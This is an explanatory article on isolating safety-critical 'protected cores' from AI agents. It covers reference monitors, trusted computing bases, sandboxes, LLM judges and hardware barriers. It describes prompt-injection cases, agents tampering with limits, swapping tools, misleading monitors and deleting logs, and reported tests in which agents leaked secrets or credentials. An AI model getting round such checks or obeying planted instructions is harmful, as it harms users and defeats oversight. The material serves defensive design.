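# Protected Cores in AI Systems: Isolating Safety-Critical Components from the Rest

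## What is a protected core?

A protected core is the small part of an AI system that the system's safety depends on and that the rest of the system cannot change or bypass. Everything else, including the AI model, is the untrusted part. The designer assumes that the untrusted part may fail or turn hostile, and builds the core so that its safety guarantee still holds if that happens.

In an assistant that handles a company's payments, the model might read invoices, decide whom to pay and draft the transfers, while a separate program holds the bank credentials and refuses any transfer above a fixed limit. The model cannot edit that program, so the limit holds even if the model misreads an invoice or follows an instruction that a fraudster hid in one. It also holds if the model is far more capable than the program, as long as the model can reach the bank only through the program.

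Computer scientists worked out most of the ideas behind protected cores in the 1970s and early 1980s, for military computers shared by many users, and much of the vocabulary dates from then. Related work uses the terms "security kernel", "safety kernel", "trusted computing base" and "runtime monitor". "Protected core" is not a standard term.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop, carrying out the action named in the model's output, such as running a command or sending a message, and adding the result to the model's next input. This software is called the harness, which *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) defines as the scaffolding that assembles the model's input and executes its actions. The rules in the harness also cover tools, prompts and memory. Because a harness is ordinary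 code, an engineer can split it into a part that the agent may edit and a part that it may not.

The model receives its user's instructions and the material it reads through the same channel, so text in a web page, e-mail or document can steer the agent away from what its user asked. Schwarz (2025), in *Countermind*, calls this indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the person typing to the model tries to override its rules. When an injection is indirect, the agent follows the planted text with the privileges of the current session, so the attacker can use the agent to reach anything it can reach for its user.

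A rule in the prompt cannot serve as the core, for the same reason. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the rule arrives in the same input as the data it should control, so the data can override it however carefully someone words the rule or trains the model. The check must be outside the model and cover every path. Even then, if the check is a second model, it reads text that the agent controls. Many production harnesses use such a model to review commands, according to *Tether* (2026).

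Writers use "protected core" and similar terms for different things. In Exo, the protected part is a layer of software beneath the code that the agent may rewrite. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) applies the phrase to five principles in an agent's written constitution that the agent may not delete or demote. In Schwarz's design, which he presents as conceptual, the protected parts are regions within the model itself that no self-modification may change. The software layer comes closest to the definition. Reading a principle does not make a model follow it, so written principles need other mechanisms to enforce them.

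### Core and sandbox

A protected core resembles a sandbox in that both place a barrier between an untrusted agent and something else. A sandbox protects the outside world from the agent, while the barrier around a protected core keeps the agent from interfering with the component that checks it.

Most designs need both a sandbox and a protected core. A sealed sandbox is enough only while the agent needs nothing from outside. Once the agent has to send e-mail or publish code, someone must make an opening in the sandbox, and some mechanism must decide what passes through. If there is a core but no sandbox, the core's check may be sound and the agent may be unable to tamper with it, but the agent may still find a network connection that the check does not monitor.

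*Kairos* (2026) puts the two together. The design treats the agent's model, its tools, its memory and every process it starts as one unit inside an isolation boundary, with a monitor outside. The monitor need not work out whether an effect came from a tool call or from a script that the agent wrote a minute ago, because it sees only what crosses the boundary. Three guarantees follow:

- every effect that leaves the isolated environment passes the monitor;
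- no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it;
- an effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable from outside.

These three guarantees hold regardless of how the agent behaves or how the monitor decides. Isolation can ensure that every action reaches the monitor, but a monitor with bad rules would still release bad actions.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but any user who could write programs might write one that seized control of the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented an expert panel's solution, which centered on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can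 be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations, such as reading or writing, in each cell.

Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough that someone can ensure its analysis and tests are complete. The payment program shows what happens when any one of these requirements is not met.

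Suppose the agent can tamper with the program because the limit is stored in a configuration file in the agent's working directory. The other two requirements still hold, since the check runs on every transfer and is ten lines long. If the agent changes the limit from 1,000 to 1,000,000, transfers up to the new limit pass the check, and the log shows them only as approved payments.

If the agent cannot reach the file but has a web browser with an open session at the bank, it can make transfers that bypass the program, even though the program is short and intact. This setup lacks complete mediation, which requires every consequential action to pass the core's check before it takes effect. Exempting a program from the check enlarges the core because, as Anderson noted, the exempt program becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.

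Finally, close the browser and let the program grow to several hundred thousand lines, with special cases for refunds, currencies and favoured suppliers. The agent cannot edit it or get around it. Somewhere in it there may be a combination of refund and currency that slips past the limit, or there may not. The program could even be flawless, but nobody is in a position to know, and Anderson held that without such knowledge there is no basis for certifying a system as secure. Hiring people to attack it does not close the gap. When such a team fails to break in, he wrote, one can say only that the state of the system is unknown. (No team known to the panel had yet failed.)

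Anderson's own bad example, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system, broke all three rules. The computer had a kind of reference monitor, a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran in a mode that suspended the register's check, so the check was not always in force. If GCOS III itself is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson thought the success of several penetration exercises was sufficient comment on its resistance to tampering.

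The idea also applies to AI agents, though the table is harder to fill in. A request to read a file names the file. *Tether* points out that earlier monitors for agents also assume structured calls with known meanings and explicit targets, whereas an agent at a terminal issues commands whose effects can be ambiguous.

### The trusted computing base

Security engineers call a component "trusted" if the guarantee relies on it, which means its failure can break the guarantee. The term misleads newcomers because it doesn't imply that the component is trustworthy, meaning that it deserves that reliance. For example, *Right to History* (2026) describes PunkGo, a kernel that checks and records what AI agents do. The paper explicitly assumes that the kernel's code implements its protocol correctly, so the kernel is trusted. There is some evidence that it is also trustworthy, because its programming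 language rules out whole classes of memory error, but a machine-checked proof remains future work.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Older definitions were narrower. Report M79-228 from MITRE, an American research organisation, used the term around 1980 for all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) used it for the kernel and "trusted processes", the programs allowed to override the kernel's rules.

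Print queues are an example of how such programs come about. On the military systems Rushby discussed, the program that queued documents for printing had to read files of every classification, so it ran at the highest level. The kernel's rules then stopped it from deleting the less secret files after it had printed them. To keep used files from piling up, designers let the program break that rule. Security then no longer depended on the kernel alone, so anyone verifying the system had to verify the print queue as well.

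For agents, *AgentKernel* (2026) recommends first asking which components one must trust to constrain an agent that may be hostile. Its answer excludes the agent, the language model and the application code. This is the right first question, but a designer's list of trusted components can still be incomplete. *Kairos* lists the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine. It also treats the connection to the company that runs the model as internal, and assumes that this company does not collude with an attacker. If it did, information could leave through that connection without the monitor's approval. That company is therefore effectively part of the trusted computing base, whether or not a designer lists it.

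Designers want the base to be small because a mistake anywhere in it can void the guarantee, and because more code takes more work to review or prove. In practice, the base tends to grow. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, complained that security kernels become large, complex and unstructured, and the problem persists. The runtime that contains Exo's "minimal" protected layer has about 20,000 lines, while the starting policy that the agent may edit has about 1,000.

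Rushby's remedy in 1981 was the separation kernel, which makes a single processor behave like a set of separate machines connected only by channels the designer chose. The kernel itself enforces no security policy. Small trusted programs inside some compartments make those decisions. For example, Rushby described a device that encrypts a computer's traffic before it reaches a network. The software on the computer's side was too big to verify, and it needed an unencrypted bypass for packet headers. He put a simple "censor" on the bypass to check that whatever passed looked like legitimate headers. With the parts in separate boxes, the censor was the only software with a security-critical task. It could not stop every covert signal, but it could reduce the amount of information they carried to an acceptable level.

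### What a core has to withstand

Anderson's first step in building a secure system was to define the threats. An AI system faces four, which require quite different defenses.

The mildest threat is accidental error. The model might delete the wrong directory, or an agent that maintains its own harness might make a faulty edit that disables both itself and the logic it needs to repair itself. Krentsel and colleagues worry about the second case. Because nobody is searching for weak spots, a fairly simple barrier can help a lot. But Anderson found that commercial systems of his day had controls only for accidents, because their designers had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic, and those systems failed when someone attacked them.

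Manipulated input involves an outside adversary who acts through the material the agent reads. Schwarz assumes an attacker who can submit any prompt and plant malicious content where the model will find it, but cannot access the model's weights or secret keys.

A model may also pursue aims that its operators did not set. The agent itself is then the adversary, and it already has tools and permissions inside the system, so the core cannot rely on the agent's account of what it is doing. *Kairos* assumes that the agent may attempt any operation on any channel and may try to mislead the monitor about the purpose of an effect. A core that remains secure under this assumption works the same whether training went wrong or an attacker has taken over, so it does not depend on anyone diagnosing the model.

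If a system can modify itself, the version that passed inspection yesterday may not be the one running today. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that the process by which an agent improves itself can also weaken the controls on its later actions. An agent can do this without attacking anything, for example by switching to another company's model, which may refuse fewer requests, while its users see the same interface. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) addresses this problem by tying permission to one current generation of an agent. A version restored from an earlier state counts as new and does not automatically inherit its predecessor's authority.

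A protected core defends only against the threats its design covers. By default, Exo checks whether a new version of the agent's code builds, which stops many mistakes but would not stop a working program that does harm. Schwarz explicitly excludes physical attacks, privileged insiders and large floods of network traffic. The reference monitor also had exclusions from the start, since Anderson assumed that the system always knows who each user is, that physical security is adequate, that the communication lines are safe and that the hardware works.

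## Which functions belong inside the core?

A function belongs inside the core if the guarantee depends on it and no smaller check can do the job instead. The designer has to write the guarantee down first, because a function that matters to one promise may be irrelevant to another. Three questions then sort the candidates:

- Could the untrusted part defeat the guarantee by changing this function? If not, the function can stay outside.
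- Can engineers make the function small and exact enough to check completely?
- Could the function run outside, while the core checks only its output? If so, only the checker needs protection.

A function is hard to place when the guarantee depends on it, nobody can check it completely, and its output is as hard to check as the function itself. The designer can narrow the function, weaken the guarantee, or include an unverified part in the core and disclose it.

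### An agent that runs cloud servers

Suppose a company rents servers from a cloud provider and has an agent keep its web shop running on them. The agent reads the servers' logs, works out what is wrong, and restarts, resizes or reconfigures machines through the provider's control interface. The company wants a guarantee that the agent cannot delete stored data, open a server to the public internet or spend more than $500 in a day without a named engineer's approval, and that everything it does to the servers is recorded.

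Planning can stay outside the core. Nobody can check a language model's planning completely, but a plan affects the servers only through the requests it produces, and the core can check those. Checking each request separately is not enough, because eleven requests to rent a $60 server can each be under the daily spending limit but together exceed it. The core therefore keeps a running total for the day, which takes a few lines of code and doesn't require analyzing the plan.

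Reading logs can stay outside the core too, even though any visitor to the shop can put an instruction to the agent into the logs, for instance by requesting a page whose address contains it. If the agent obeys, the resulting request still has to pass the core. *AgentKernel* instead puts a four-stage filter for incoming text inside its kernel. The stages label each piece of text by its source, match known attack patterns, use a language model to look for manipulative intent, and look for attacks spread over several turns. Such a filter should reduce the number of bad requests, but the company's guarantee doesn't depend on it. If the company adds a rule that any request prompted by untrusted text needs approval, however, the labelling has to move inside the core, because an agent that could relabel the text could skip the approval.

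The credentials that the provider accepts belong inside the core, because anyone who holds a key that can delete the database can delete it without anyone's approval. The core uses the keys on the agent's behalf. In *AgentKernel*, the agent's code can request a signature but never sees the private key that produces it. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested how well four open-source agents protect such secrets. The four agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, all run in the user's own environment and accept third-party extensions. The researchers put a secret in the user's home folder and asked each agent, over a chat channel, to fetch it. OpenClaw, which uses no sandbox by default, sent the secret back, but the other three did not.

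Permission checks are the easiest case. An agent that could edit the list of permitted operations could permit itself anything, and looking up a request in a list is exact enough to test thoroughly. *AgentKernel* combines three lists: what the developer built the agent to do, what the operator granted, and what the present context allows. The agent may do only what appears in all three:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

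Suppose the developer's list allows restarting, resizing and deleting servers, the company's list allows restarting and resizing, and a freeze during a sale allows only restarting. The agent can then only restart servers. A careless addition to one list cannot let the agent do something that either of the other two leaves out. The rule doesn't help if all three lists allow too much, and the paper leaves open who should write them.

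Only part of the approval rule belongs inside the core. The core has to decide which requests wait for an engineer and receive the engineer's answer, since an agent that could forge a "yes" could bypass approval. The agent can give the reasons for a change, but the core should describe what the change will do, because the agent could present a deletion as a tidy-up.

An approval rule can add a lot of machinery to a kernel, as it does in PunkGo, the kernel described in *Right to History*. When a request matches a rule that calls for approval, PunkGo reserves the units the request would use from the agent's budget, logs the request and waits. If a person approves, the kernel repeats its checks, because the agent's permissions may have changed in the meantime. If the person refuses or the request times out, the agent loses 20% of the reserved units, so it can't flood people with requests without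 using up its budget. In one test, an agent lost 3 of the 15 units reserved for a refused request.

The action log also belongs inside the core, because the company's guarantee promises a record. Pirch and colleagues report that most current agents keep their logs in a plain file that a malicious tool can overwrite. They gave each of the four agents a secret, which ended up in its session log, and then told it to delete the log's contents. Three of the four agents complied. When they repeated the test on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models, the attack failed only on OpenClaw with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

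The log in *Right to History* makes such changes detectable. For each entry, the kernel computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the entry changes. It hashes these fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one value, the root, remains. In a test that altered the third of five entries directly in storage, the entry no longer matched the original root. Someone with full control of the machine could still change an entry and recompute the hashes up to a new root, so an outside party needs to keep a copy of an earlier root.

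It also matters who writes the log entries. In PunkGo, the agent runs each command itself, then submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output to the kernel, which checks the format and records the claim. *Right to History* acknowledges this and compares it to the public logs of website certificates, which also record claims without verifying them. But a log of what the agent says it did would not meet the company's guarantee. This design also weakens the approval rule. Since a submission must already contain the command's results, a hold appears to delay only the log entry, not the command, unless something else makes the agent wait. The solution is simple in the cloud example because the core holds the keys, so it sends each request to the provider itself and can record what it sent.

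PunkGo also leaves refused actions out of its log by default. In a test with 20 actions, it logged the 15 permitted ones but not the five forbidden ones. *Right to History* argues that the cost of each attempt discourages an agent from probing its limits, yet the kernel it describes rejects a forbidden action before calculating any cost. The company would probably want refusals logged, because a run of them is an early sign of trouble.

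The stop control goes inside the core because the agent could otherwise disable it. It can be very small, since it only has to revoke the agent's keys and suspend its processes. Almost anything can trigger it, including an unreliable monitor outside the core, because a mistaken stop reduces uptime but breaks none of the company's promises. The stop also has to reach any sub-agents that the agent has started. *AgentKernel* handles this by making every sub-agent's identity depend on its parent's, so revoking the parent's identity also revokes those of its sub-agents.

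Whether grading belongs inside the core depends on how the grades are used. If a manager reads them in a weekly report, the grader can stay outside. If the agent can skip approvals after fifty clean changes, the grader belongs inside, because otherwise the agent could defeat the guarantee by raising its own grades. The grader then needs criteria that someone can check, such as "the server answered within a second for an hour after the change" rather than "the agent handled the incident well." *AgentKernel* includes a comparison of the agent's stated plan with a record of its actions, which exposes steps that the model claims to have taken but didn't. The comparison cannot show that the plan was good, and if the record came from the agent, as in PunkGo, the grader would be relying on the agent's own account of what it did.

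The agent may edit its own prompts. The guarantee already assumes that the model may request anything, so a bad prompt gives it no new power. Changes to tools are more dangerous because, if the core approves a tool by name, an agent that can replace the program behind that name can get approval for one action and perform another. Pirch and colleagues describe how an extension could do this by overwriting a helper script or changing where the system looks for programs. They recommend a fixed register of tools. The core would hold this register for every tool that has its own privileges, and the agent could freely write tools that hold no keys and reach the servers only through the core.

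### Where published designs draw the line

The table describes three designs and includes Exo, whose agent may rewrite much of its own harness, for comparison. The entry for Pirch and colleagues differs slightly from the others because it shows a common architecture they derived from existing agents. That architecture has a "runtime core" that handles events and scheduling and an "agent core" that communicates with the model and calls tools.

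| Design | Inside | Outside | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PunkGo's kernel, in *Right to History* | Action log, budget ledger, permission checker, format checker, generator of proofs about the log | Agents, tools, user interfaces, network | Kernel code and hardware work correctly; the hash function is sound; no attacker has full control of the machine |
| *AgentKernel* | Identity registry, local kernel with the agent's private key, adapters for model, tools and storage, operating-system hooks, cryptographic code, two language-model classifiers | The agent, its own model, application code | The adapters are the only route to the model, tools and storage; the host operating system is sound; the registry's signing key stays secret |
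| Runtime core, in Pirch and colleagues | Event loop and scheduling; optionally also protection for credentials, session data and parts of memory | Agent core, model, tools, extensions | The attacker knows the source code but has no direct access to the machine; the initial pairing of a user's chat account with the agent is secure |
| Exo | A layer of software beneath the code that the agent may edit | The agent's editable policy code | The main danger is a faulty edit, not an attack |

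PunkGo's core is small because it does little. It can show that nobody has secretly altered the record, but other components have to contain the agents. *AgentKernel* proposes controlling what agents read, remember and do, which requires far more trusted code. The runtime core is only potentially a protected core, because in many of the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the model's output, the tools, the memory and the file access all share one trust domain. In those agents, separating the runtime core from the agent core organises the code but doesn't protect anything.

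*AgentKernel* leaves the two classifiers in the table out of its formal list of trusted components, but acknowledges in its discussion of limitations that their decisions directly affect what reaches the agent and what the agent may do. The omission is understandable, since the most disputed question about the core's contents is whether they may include a language model at all.

### Can a language model act as judge?

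Some harms are hard to express as rules. Suppose the cloud agent copies the customer database to a storage area that the company owns. Both the operation and the destination are on the permitted list. The copy is appropriate as a nightly backup, but it is a data leak if an advertising agency can read that storage area. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved destination, but not from sending too much information to an approved one. Medical details, for example, may be appropriate in a health application but a violation in a restaurant booking.

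*The Asimov Safety Architecture for Autonomous AI Agents* (Baysal, 2026) argues for putting a model in the path of every action. The document is an individual's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, and it expired in September 2026 without becoming one. The proposed system first checks each action against a denylist of known dangerous patterns. If nothing matches, a separate model, called the judge, receives only the action and the operator's rules and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. If the judge is unavailable or its answer is unreadable, the system blocks the action.

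The judge receives none of the conversation because a model can become more permissive as a conversation goes on. Baysal reports that when one model both planned actions and enforced the rules, by turn 15 it permitted the same action it had refused at turn 3, although the rules had not changed. He presents this as the reason for his design, not as a formal study, and does not report the number of trials.

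He argues that fixed rules alone miss every attack nobody wrote down, which is true of a denylist. A list of permitted operations instead blocks whatever its author didn't think of, and both PunkGo and *AgentKernel* deny by default. Such a list would block an agent that found a new way to delete data. A judge is therefore needed for cases like the database copy, where the operation is generally permitted but wrong on this occasion.

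The three questions all give reasons to keep the judge out of the core. If the guarantee rests on the judge's verdict, an agent that can sway the judge can defeat the guarantee. The agent doesn't need access to the judge's code to do this, because it writes the request that the judge reads. The judge is also a language model, which nobody can check completely. Even if the judge gives a reason for its verdict, the core could verify that verdict only by judging the action again. Baysal says the main known weakness of his architecture is that a single harmful action that looks safe can get through. *AgentKernel* acknowledges that it is still unknown how well its own classifiers resist such attacks.

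Judges also need context, which an attacker may be able to manipulate. Tran and colleagues have their judge gather the user's intent, the current task, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's recent activity, which might let it tell a backup from a leak. But some of this context comes from the agent, and they acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate it until the judge authorises something it should have refused. Baysal's judge avoids this problem by receiving no context, but that leaves it little basis for deciding about the database copy. (He nevertheless credits it with catching "context-dependent" threats, which is hard to reconcile with the design.) The core could partly solve the problem by supplying context that it collected itself, such as the engineer's original ticket and its own action log, and ignoring the agent's explanations.

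Tran and colleagues try to limit how often the judge has to decide. Each agent has a sidecar, a program that all its outside actions pass through, and a control plane that the agents cannot reach supplies the sidecars with policy. A router in the sidecar sorts requests by type of action, sensitivity of the resource and level of risk. Clear-cut requests go to an engine that applies fixed rules, such as access lists, tool permissions and rate limits. Requests that depend on purpose or circumstances go to a "semantic engine", which can allow, deny or modify them, or pass them to a person. In the cloud example, a restart would go to the fixed rules. A request to send a log extract to an outside support firm would go to the semantic engine, which might first remove the customers' addresses.

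They also want to turn judgement into fixed checks where possible. Their example is a function that takes the sender, the recipient, the task and the labels on the data, and returns whether that flow is permitted. People then make the judgement when they write the policy, and the core only looks up the answer, though this still depends on the data being labelled correctly.

This is a reference design, and Tran and colleagues report no tests of it. Its weak point is the router, which has to be part of the core because a misrouted request never reaches the check intended for it. They list accurate risk classification as an open problem. As they describe it, each request also takes only one path, so on the semantic path the judge's "allow" may be the final decision.

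Whether the judge's approval is enough to permit an action matters more than whether the judge counts as part of the core. If every action must pass both the fixed rules and the judge, as in Baysal's design, the system never permits an action that the rules forbid, even if the judge errs badly or an attacker controls all its answers. Any guarantee that the rules provide alone therefore still holds, provided the judge has no other powers, such as access to the keys. The drawback is that the core blocks more safe actions, and a hostile judge could block everything, including an urgent repair.

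If the judge can permit actions that the rules would have refused, its mistakes enlarge the set of possible actions. This can happen without anyone meaning to weaken the system. Suppose the company's engineers tire of approving routine deletions and let a model approve them. The promise that no data disappears without a named engineer's consent is now false, although the permission checker's code has not changed. Adding a judge that can only veto actions is sensible, but it should not replace an approval on which a guarantee depends. A promise that rests on the judge's decisions, such as "no customer data goes to the wrong recipient", can be no more reliable than the judge's measured error rate allows.

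### Why cores grow

Each addition to a core usually has a good reason. A rule may need a fact, and whatever supplies that fact then becomes part of the core. The rule about untrusted text, for example, requires text to be labelled. If the agent has long-term memory, the labels must also follow the text into and out of memory. *AgentKernel* does this by working out which pieces of source text support each remembered item, but concedes that an attacker could blur the boundaries between those pieces to make an item look more trustworthy than it is. The guarantee behind a one-line rule therefore depends on a hard problem in text analysis.

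The core also grows when agents from different companies need to verify one another. *AgentKernel* relies on a remote registry to sign the agents' identities, and anyone who stole the registry's signing key could forge any of them. Exceptions also add to the core, as Rushby's print queue showed.

Each function that the guarantee depends on adds another way for it to fail. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that each of six components works, and their failures are independent. She can be about 94% sure that all six work. If one of them is a classifier and she is only 90% sure of it, the figure falls to about 86%, so one doubtful component can undo careful work on the others. Reviewers also have to consider how components affect each other, and six components form fifteen pairs.

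*AgentKernel*'s later count lists six kinds of trusted component, spanning distributed services, operating-system code and language models, so few reviewers could assess them all. The paper describes this trusted base as large and not minimised, and raises the question of whether the model that validates actions could be removed if the fixed rules were expressive enough.

Moving functions out of the core helps only if they also lose their privileges. Pirch and colleagues make this point about Nanobot, whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines because most of its functions are separate tools. Seven of the fifteen applicable attacks succeeded even with Nanobot's optional sandbox switched on. One of them required no technical skill. A user told the agent a secret, and the agent revealed it to another user who asked.

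## How is the core kept out of reach of the rest of the system?

A barrier has to stop the agent from changing the core's functions, and stronger barriers give the agent fewer ways to reach the core. For example, the permission checker for an agent that runs a company's cloud servers could be a few lines in the agent's own program or run on a separate computer. Every barrier relies on something the agent cannot influence, such as the operating system or the processor, and whatever it relies on becomes part of the trusted computing base.

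### Barriers within one operating system

The weakest barrier is a check that runs in the same process (running program) as the agent. The harness calls the checker before it runs a tool, but only the program's code enforces this. All the code in a process shares one memory, so the company has to trust all of it, including any extensions. If the agent manages to run its own code there, that code can overwrite the list of permitted operations or call the cloud provider directly.

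A program can also act on untrusted material before checking whether to trust it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a flaw in Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on the user's machine. Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. The settings could name commands to run automatically, so an attacker's project could run code before the user answered. Anthropic fixed the flaw by having Claude Code read project settings only after the user accepts.

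Running the checker as a separate process gives it its own memory. The processor translates every address a program uses through a table, and the program cannot address memory that its table leaves out. Only the operating system's kernel, which has full control of the hardware, can change that table. The company must trust the kernel and any program allowed to interfere with others. If the agent and the checker run under the same user account, the agent may be able to stop the checker or edit its files without exploiting any flaw. The checker also has to read the agent's requests, and a bug in the code that reads them could give the agent control of the checker.

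The kernel can also restrict what the agent's process may do. On Linux, seccomp limits which system calls (requests to the kernel) a program may make, and Landlock limits which files it may open. A container combines restrictions like these so that a group of programs can access only its own files and network. These restrictions apply to any code the agent writes, because the kernel enforces them from outside the process. They fail if an administrator mistakenly leaves a way around them or if the agent can exploit a flaw in the kernel. The agent and the checker share that kernel, so an agent that takes it over controls both.

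### How much a smaller kernel would help

The Linux kernel had about 26 million lines of code in 2018, all of it privileged. At an optimistic one bug per 2,000 lines, it would contain about 13,000 bugs. A microkernel keeps only basic jobs, such as managing memory and passing messages, in privileged code. File systems, network software and device drivers run as separate processes with few rights.

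In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) estimated how much this design would have helped against real flaws. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that a public database rated as critical in late 2017 and imagined the same functions running on seL4, a microkernel of about 9,000 lines whose developers have proved its code correct. For each flaw, they considered what an attacker could still do to a bug-free application that uses the network, stored files and the display. Two authors judged each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. They excluded three flaws for lack of information, leaving 112.

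| Effect of the small-kernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Application no longer affected | 33 | 29% |
| Application no longer affected, if the kernel is also proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only deny the application a service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or alter some of the application's data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

A recount of the individual verdicts gives the same totals. The paper's headline figure is 96%, the share of flaws that would no longer be critical, but this includes the 43 that would still expose or corrupt data. A protected core has to keep its keys secret and its rules intact, so the more relevant figure is the 40% of flaws that a microkernel proved correct would eliminate. Adding the flaws that could only deny a service brings the share to 57%.

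Biggs and colleagues estimate a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points. Nobody attacked a real system, and the study assumes an application that protects itself, for example by encrypting and signing everything it sends over the network. Heiser helped develop seL4, so he was not a neutral judge of it. The direction of the result is still convincing, because a faulty driver with few rights can do less damage than one inside the kernel.

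A small kernel isn't enough on its own. Heiser's later article *seL4* cites critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built on microkernels to argue for proof. Even a proof covers only the kernel. One of the five flaws the design didn't help with was in a phone's touchscreen driver, which could reach the chip that stores the startup software. An attacker could replace that software and take control before any kernel started.

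### Virtual machines, and how Anthropic isolates Claude

A virtual machine gives the agent a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program outside it, the hypervisor, enforces the boundary with the processor's help. If the agent takes over the kernel, it controls only the simulated computer, and the checker runs outside that. The company has to trust the hypervisor, the host machine's operating system, and the software that imitates disks and network cards. A flaw in any of these could let the agent out. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases of agents escaping from virtual machines as well as containers.

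Anthropic uses different barriers for different products. In the chat product claude.ai, code that Claude writes runs on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's machine. It runs in a container that uses gVisor, a program that handles most system calls itself so that they rarely reach the real kernel. The container's files last for one session.

Claude Code needs the user's files and tools, so it cannot be completely isolated from them. At first it asked permission before each write, command or network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions that let the agent read files but write only in its workspace, and block network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. A privileged process outside the sandbox still decides whether the restrictions apply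 to each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can lead to a command running unrestricted.

In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so nothing marked it as suspicious to the model's defenses. A boundary that blocked access to the credentials file or the outside address would have prevented this regardless of who gave the instruction.

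Claude Cowork is for office workers, who often can't judge whether a command is safe, so it uses a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user selects. Credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Originally the whole agent ran inside, and no outside process had the authority to grant exceptions. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop onto the host computer and left only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the security impact minimal because the virtual machine still confines any code the agent runs. However, a flaw in the loop's software would now be more serious, since that software runs directly on the user's computer.

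Anthropic reports that the standard barriers held but the software it had built around them failed. Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file, together with an attacker's account key, could make Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service, even though the virtual machine worked as designed.

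Anthropic's fix was a second filter inside the virtual machine, which accepts only requests that carry that machine's own session token. The filter is inside because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. But there it is exposed to an agent that gains administrator rights in the virtual machine. Anthropic says only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms are enforced from outside the virtual machine and would still work if an agent gained those rights.

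Isolation also hides the agent from the user's employer. Security software on the host cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to collect event logs afterwards instead of watching the agent live.

### Trusted execution environments and separate chips

With all of these barriers, anyone who controls the host operating system also controls the core. This matters if the company doesn't trust its cloud provider or if the agent might escape onto the host. A trusted execution environment moves enforcement into the processor. One common form is the confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor can start and stop it but cannot read or alter its private memory. Intel's version is TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP and Arm's is CCA. The company no longer has to trust the host operating system, but it must trust the processor, its firmware and its manufacturer. A flaw in the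 firmware or hardware would breach the barrier.

A trusted execution environment isolates its contents from the host but not from each other. If the agent and the checker run in the same confidential virtual machine, the host cannot tamper with the checker, but an agent that takes over the machine's kernel can.

A separate chip or computer isolates the core more strongly because the core is physically apart from the agent and no longer shares a processor or memory with it. Only a link connects the two. The company has to trust the second machine's software and administrators. The agent could still get in through a bug in the code that reads messages from the link, or with an administrator's password that works on both machines.

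One option is a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest running the network and file rules on such a card and keeping credentials and logging out of reach of the agent and the host computer as well. Nvidia promotes this approach in its Sentry architecture. The separation is incomplete because the card exchanges data with the host through memory buffers, which the design must also protect.

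### Separation in time

Even a core that nobody can alter cannot protect anything if it never runs. An agent could start thousands of processes, by mistake or on purpose, and leave the core no processor time. The kernel can prevent this by using a hardware timer to interrupt the agent and run the core on a fixed schedule. Suppose the core gets 2 milliseconds in every 10. A request that needs 1 millisecond of checking then takes at most 9 milliseconds if no other requests are waiting, however many processes the agent starts.

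The agent could still flood the checker with requests, so the queue needs a limit, and the stop control should bypass the queue. The core also needs reserved memory and disk space, since an agent could otherwise fill the disk that stores the log.

The schedule helps only if the kernel never delays the core for too long. Biggs and colleagues reported in 2018 that seL4 was the only memory-protecting operating system in the literature with a rigorous analysis of its longest possible delays.

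Trusted execution environments generally don't guarantee processor time. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) explains that availability is not a security goal of TDX, because the host can always withhold resources. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI models confidentially, excludes denial of service for the same reason.

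If every request must pass the checker, starving the checker of computing resources blocks the agent's actions, so the system fails closed. Starving a stop control is more dangerous because the agent keeps running. One solution is to make the agent's keys expire every minute unless the core renews them, so the agent loses access if the core cannot run. This does not help a vehicle that needs the core to apply the brakes in time.

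### Leaks through shared hardware

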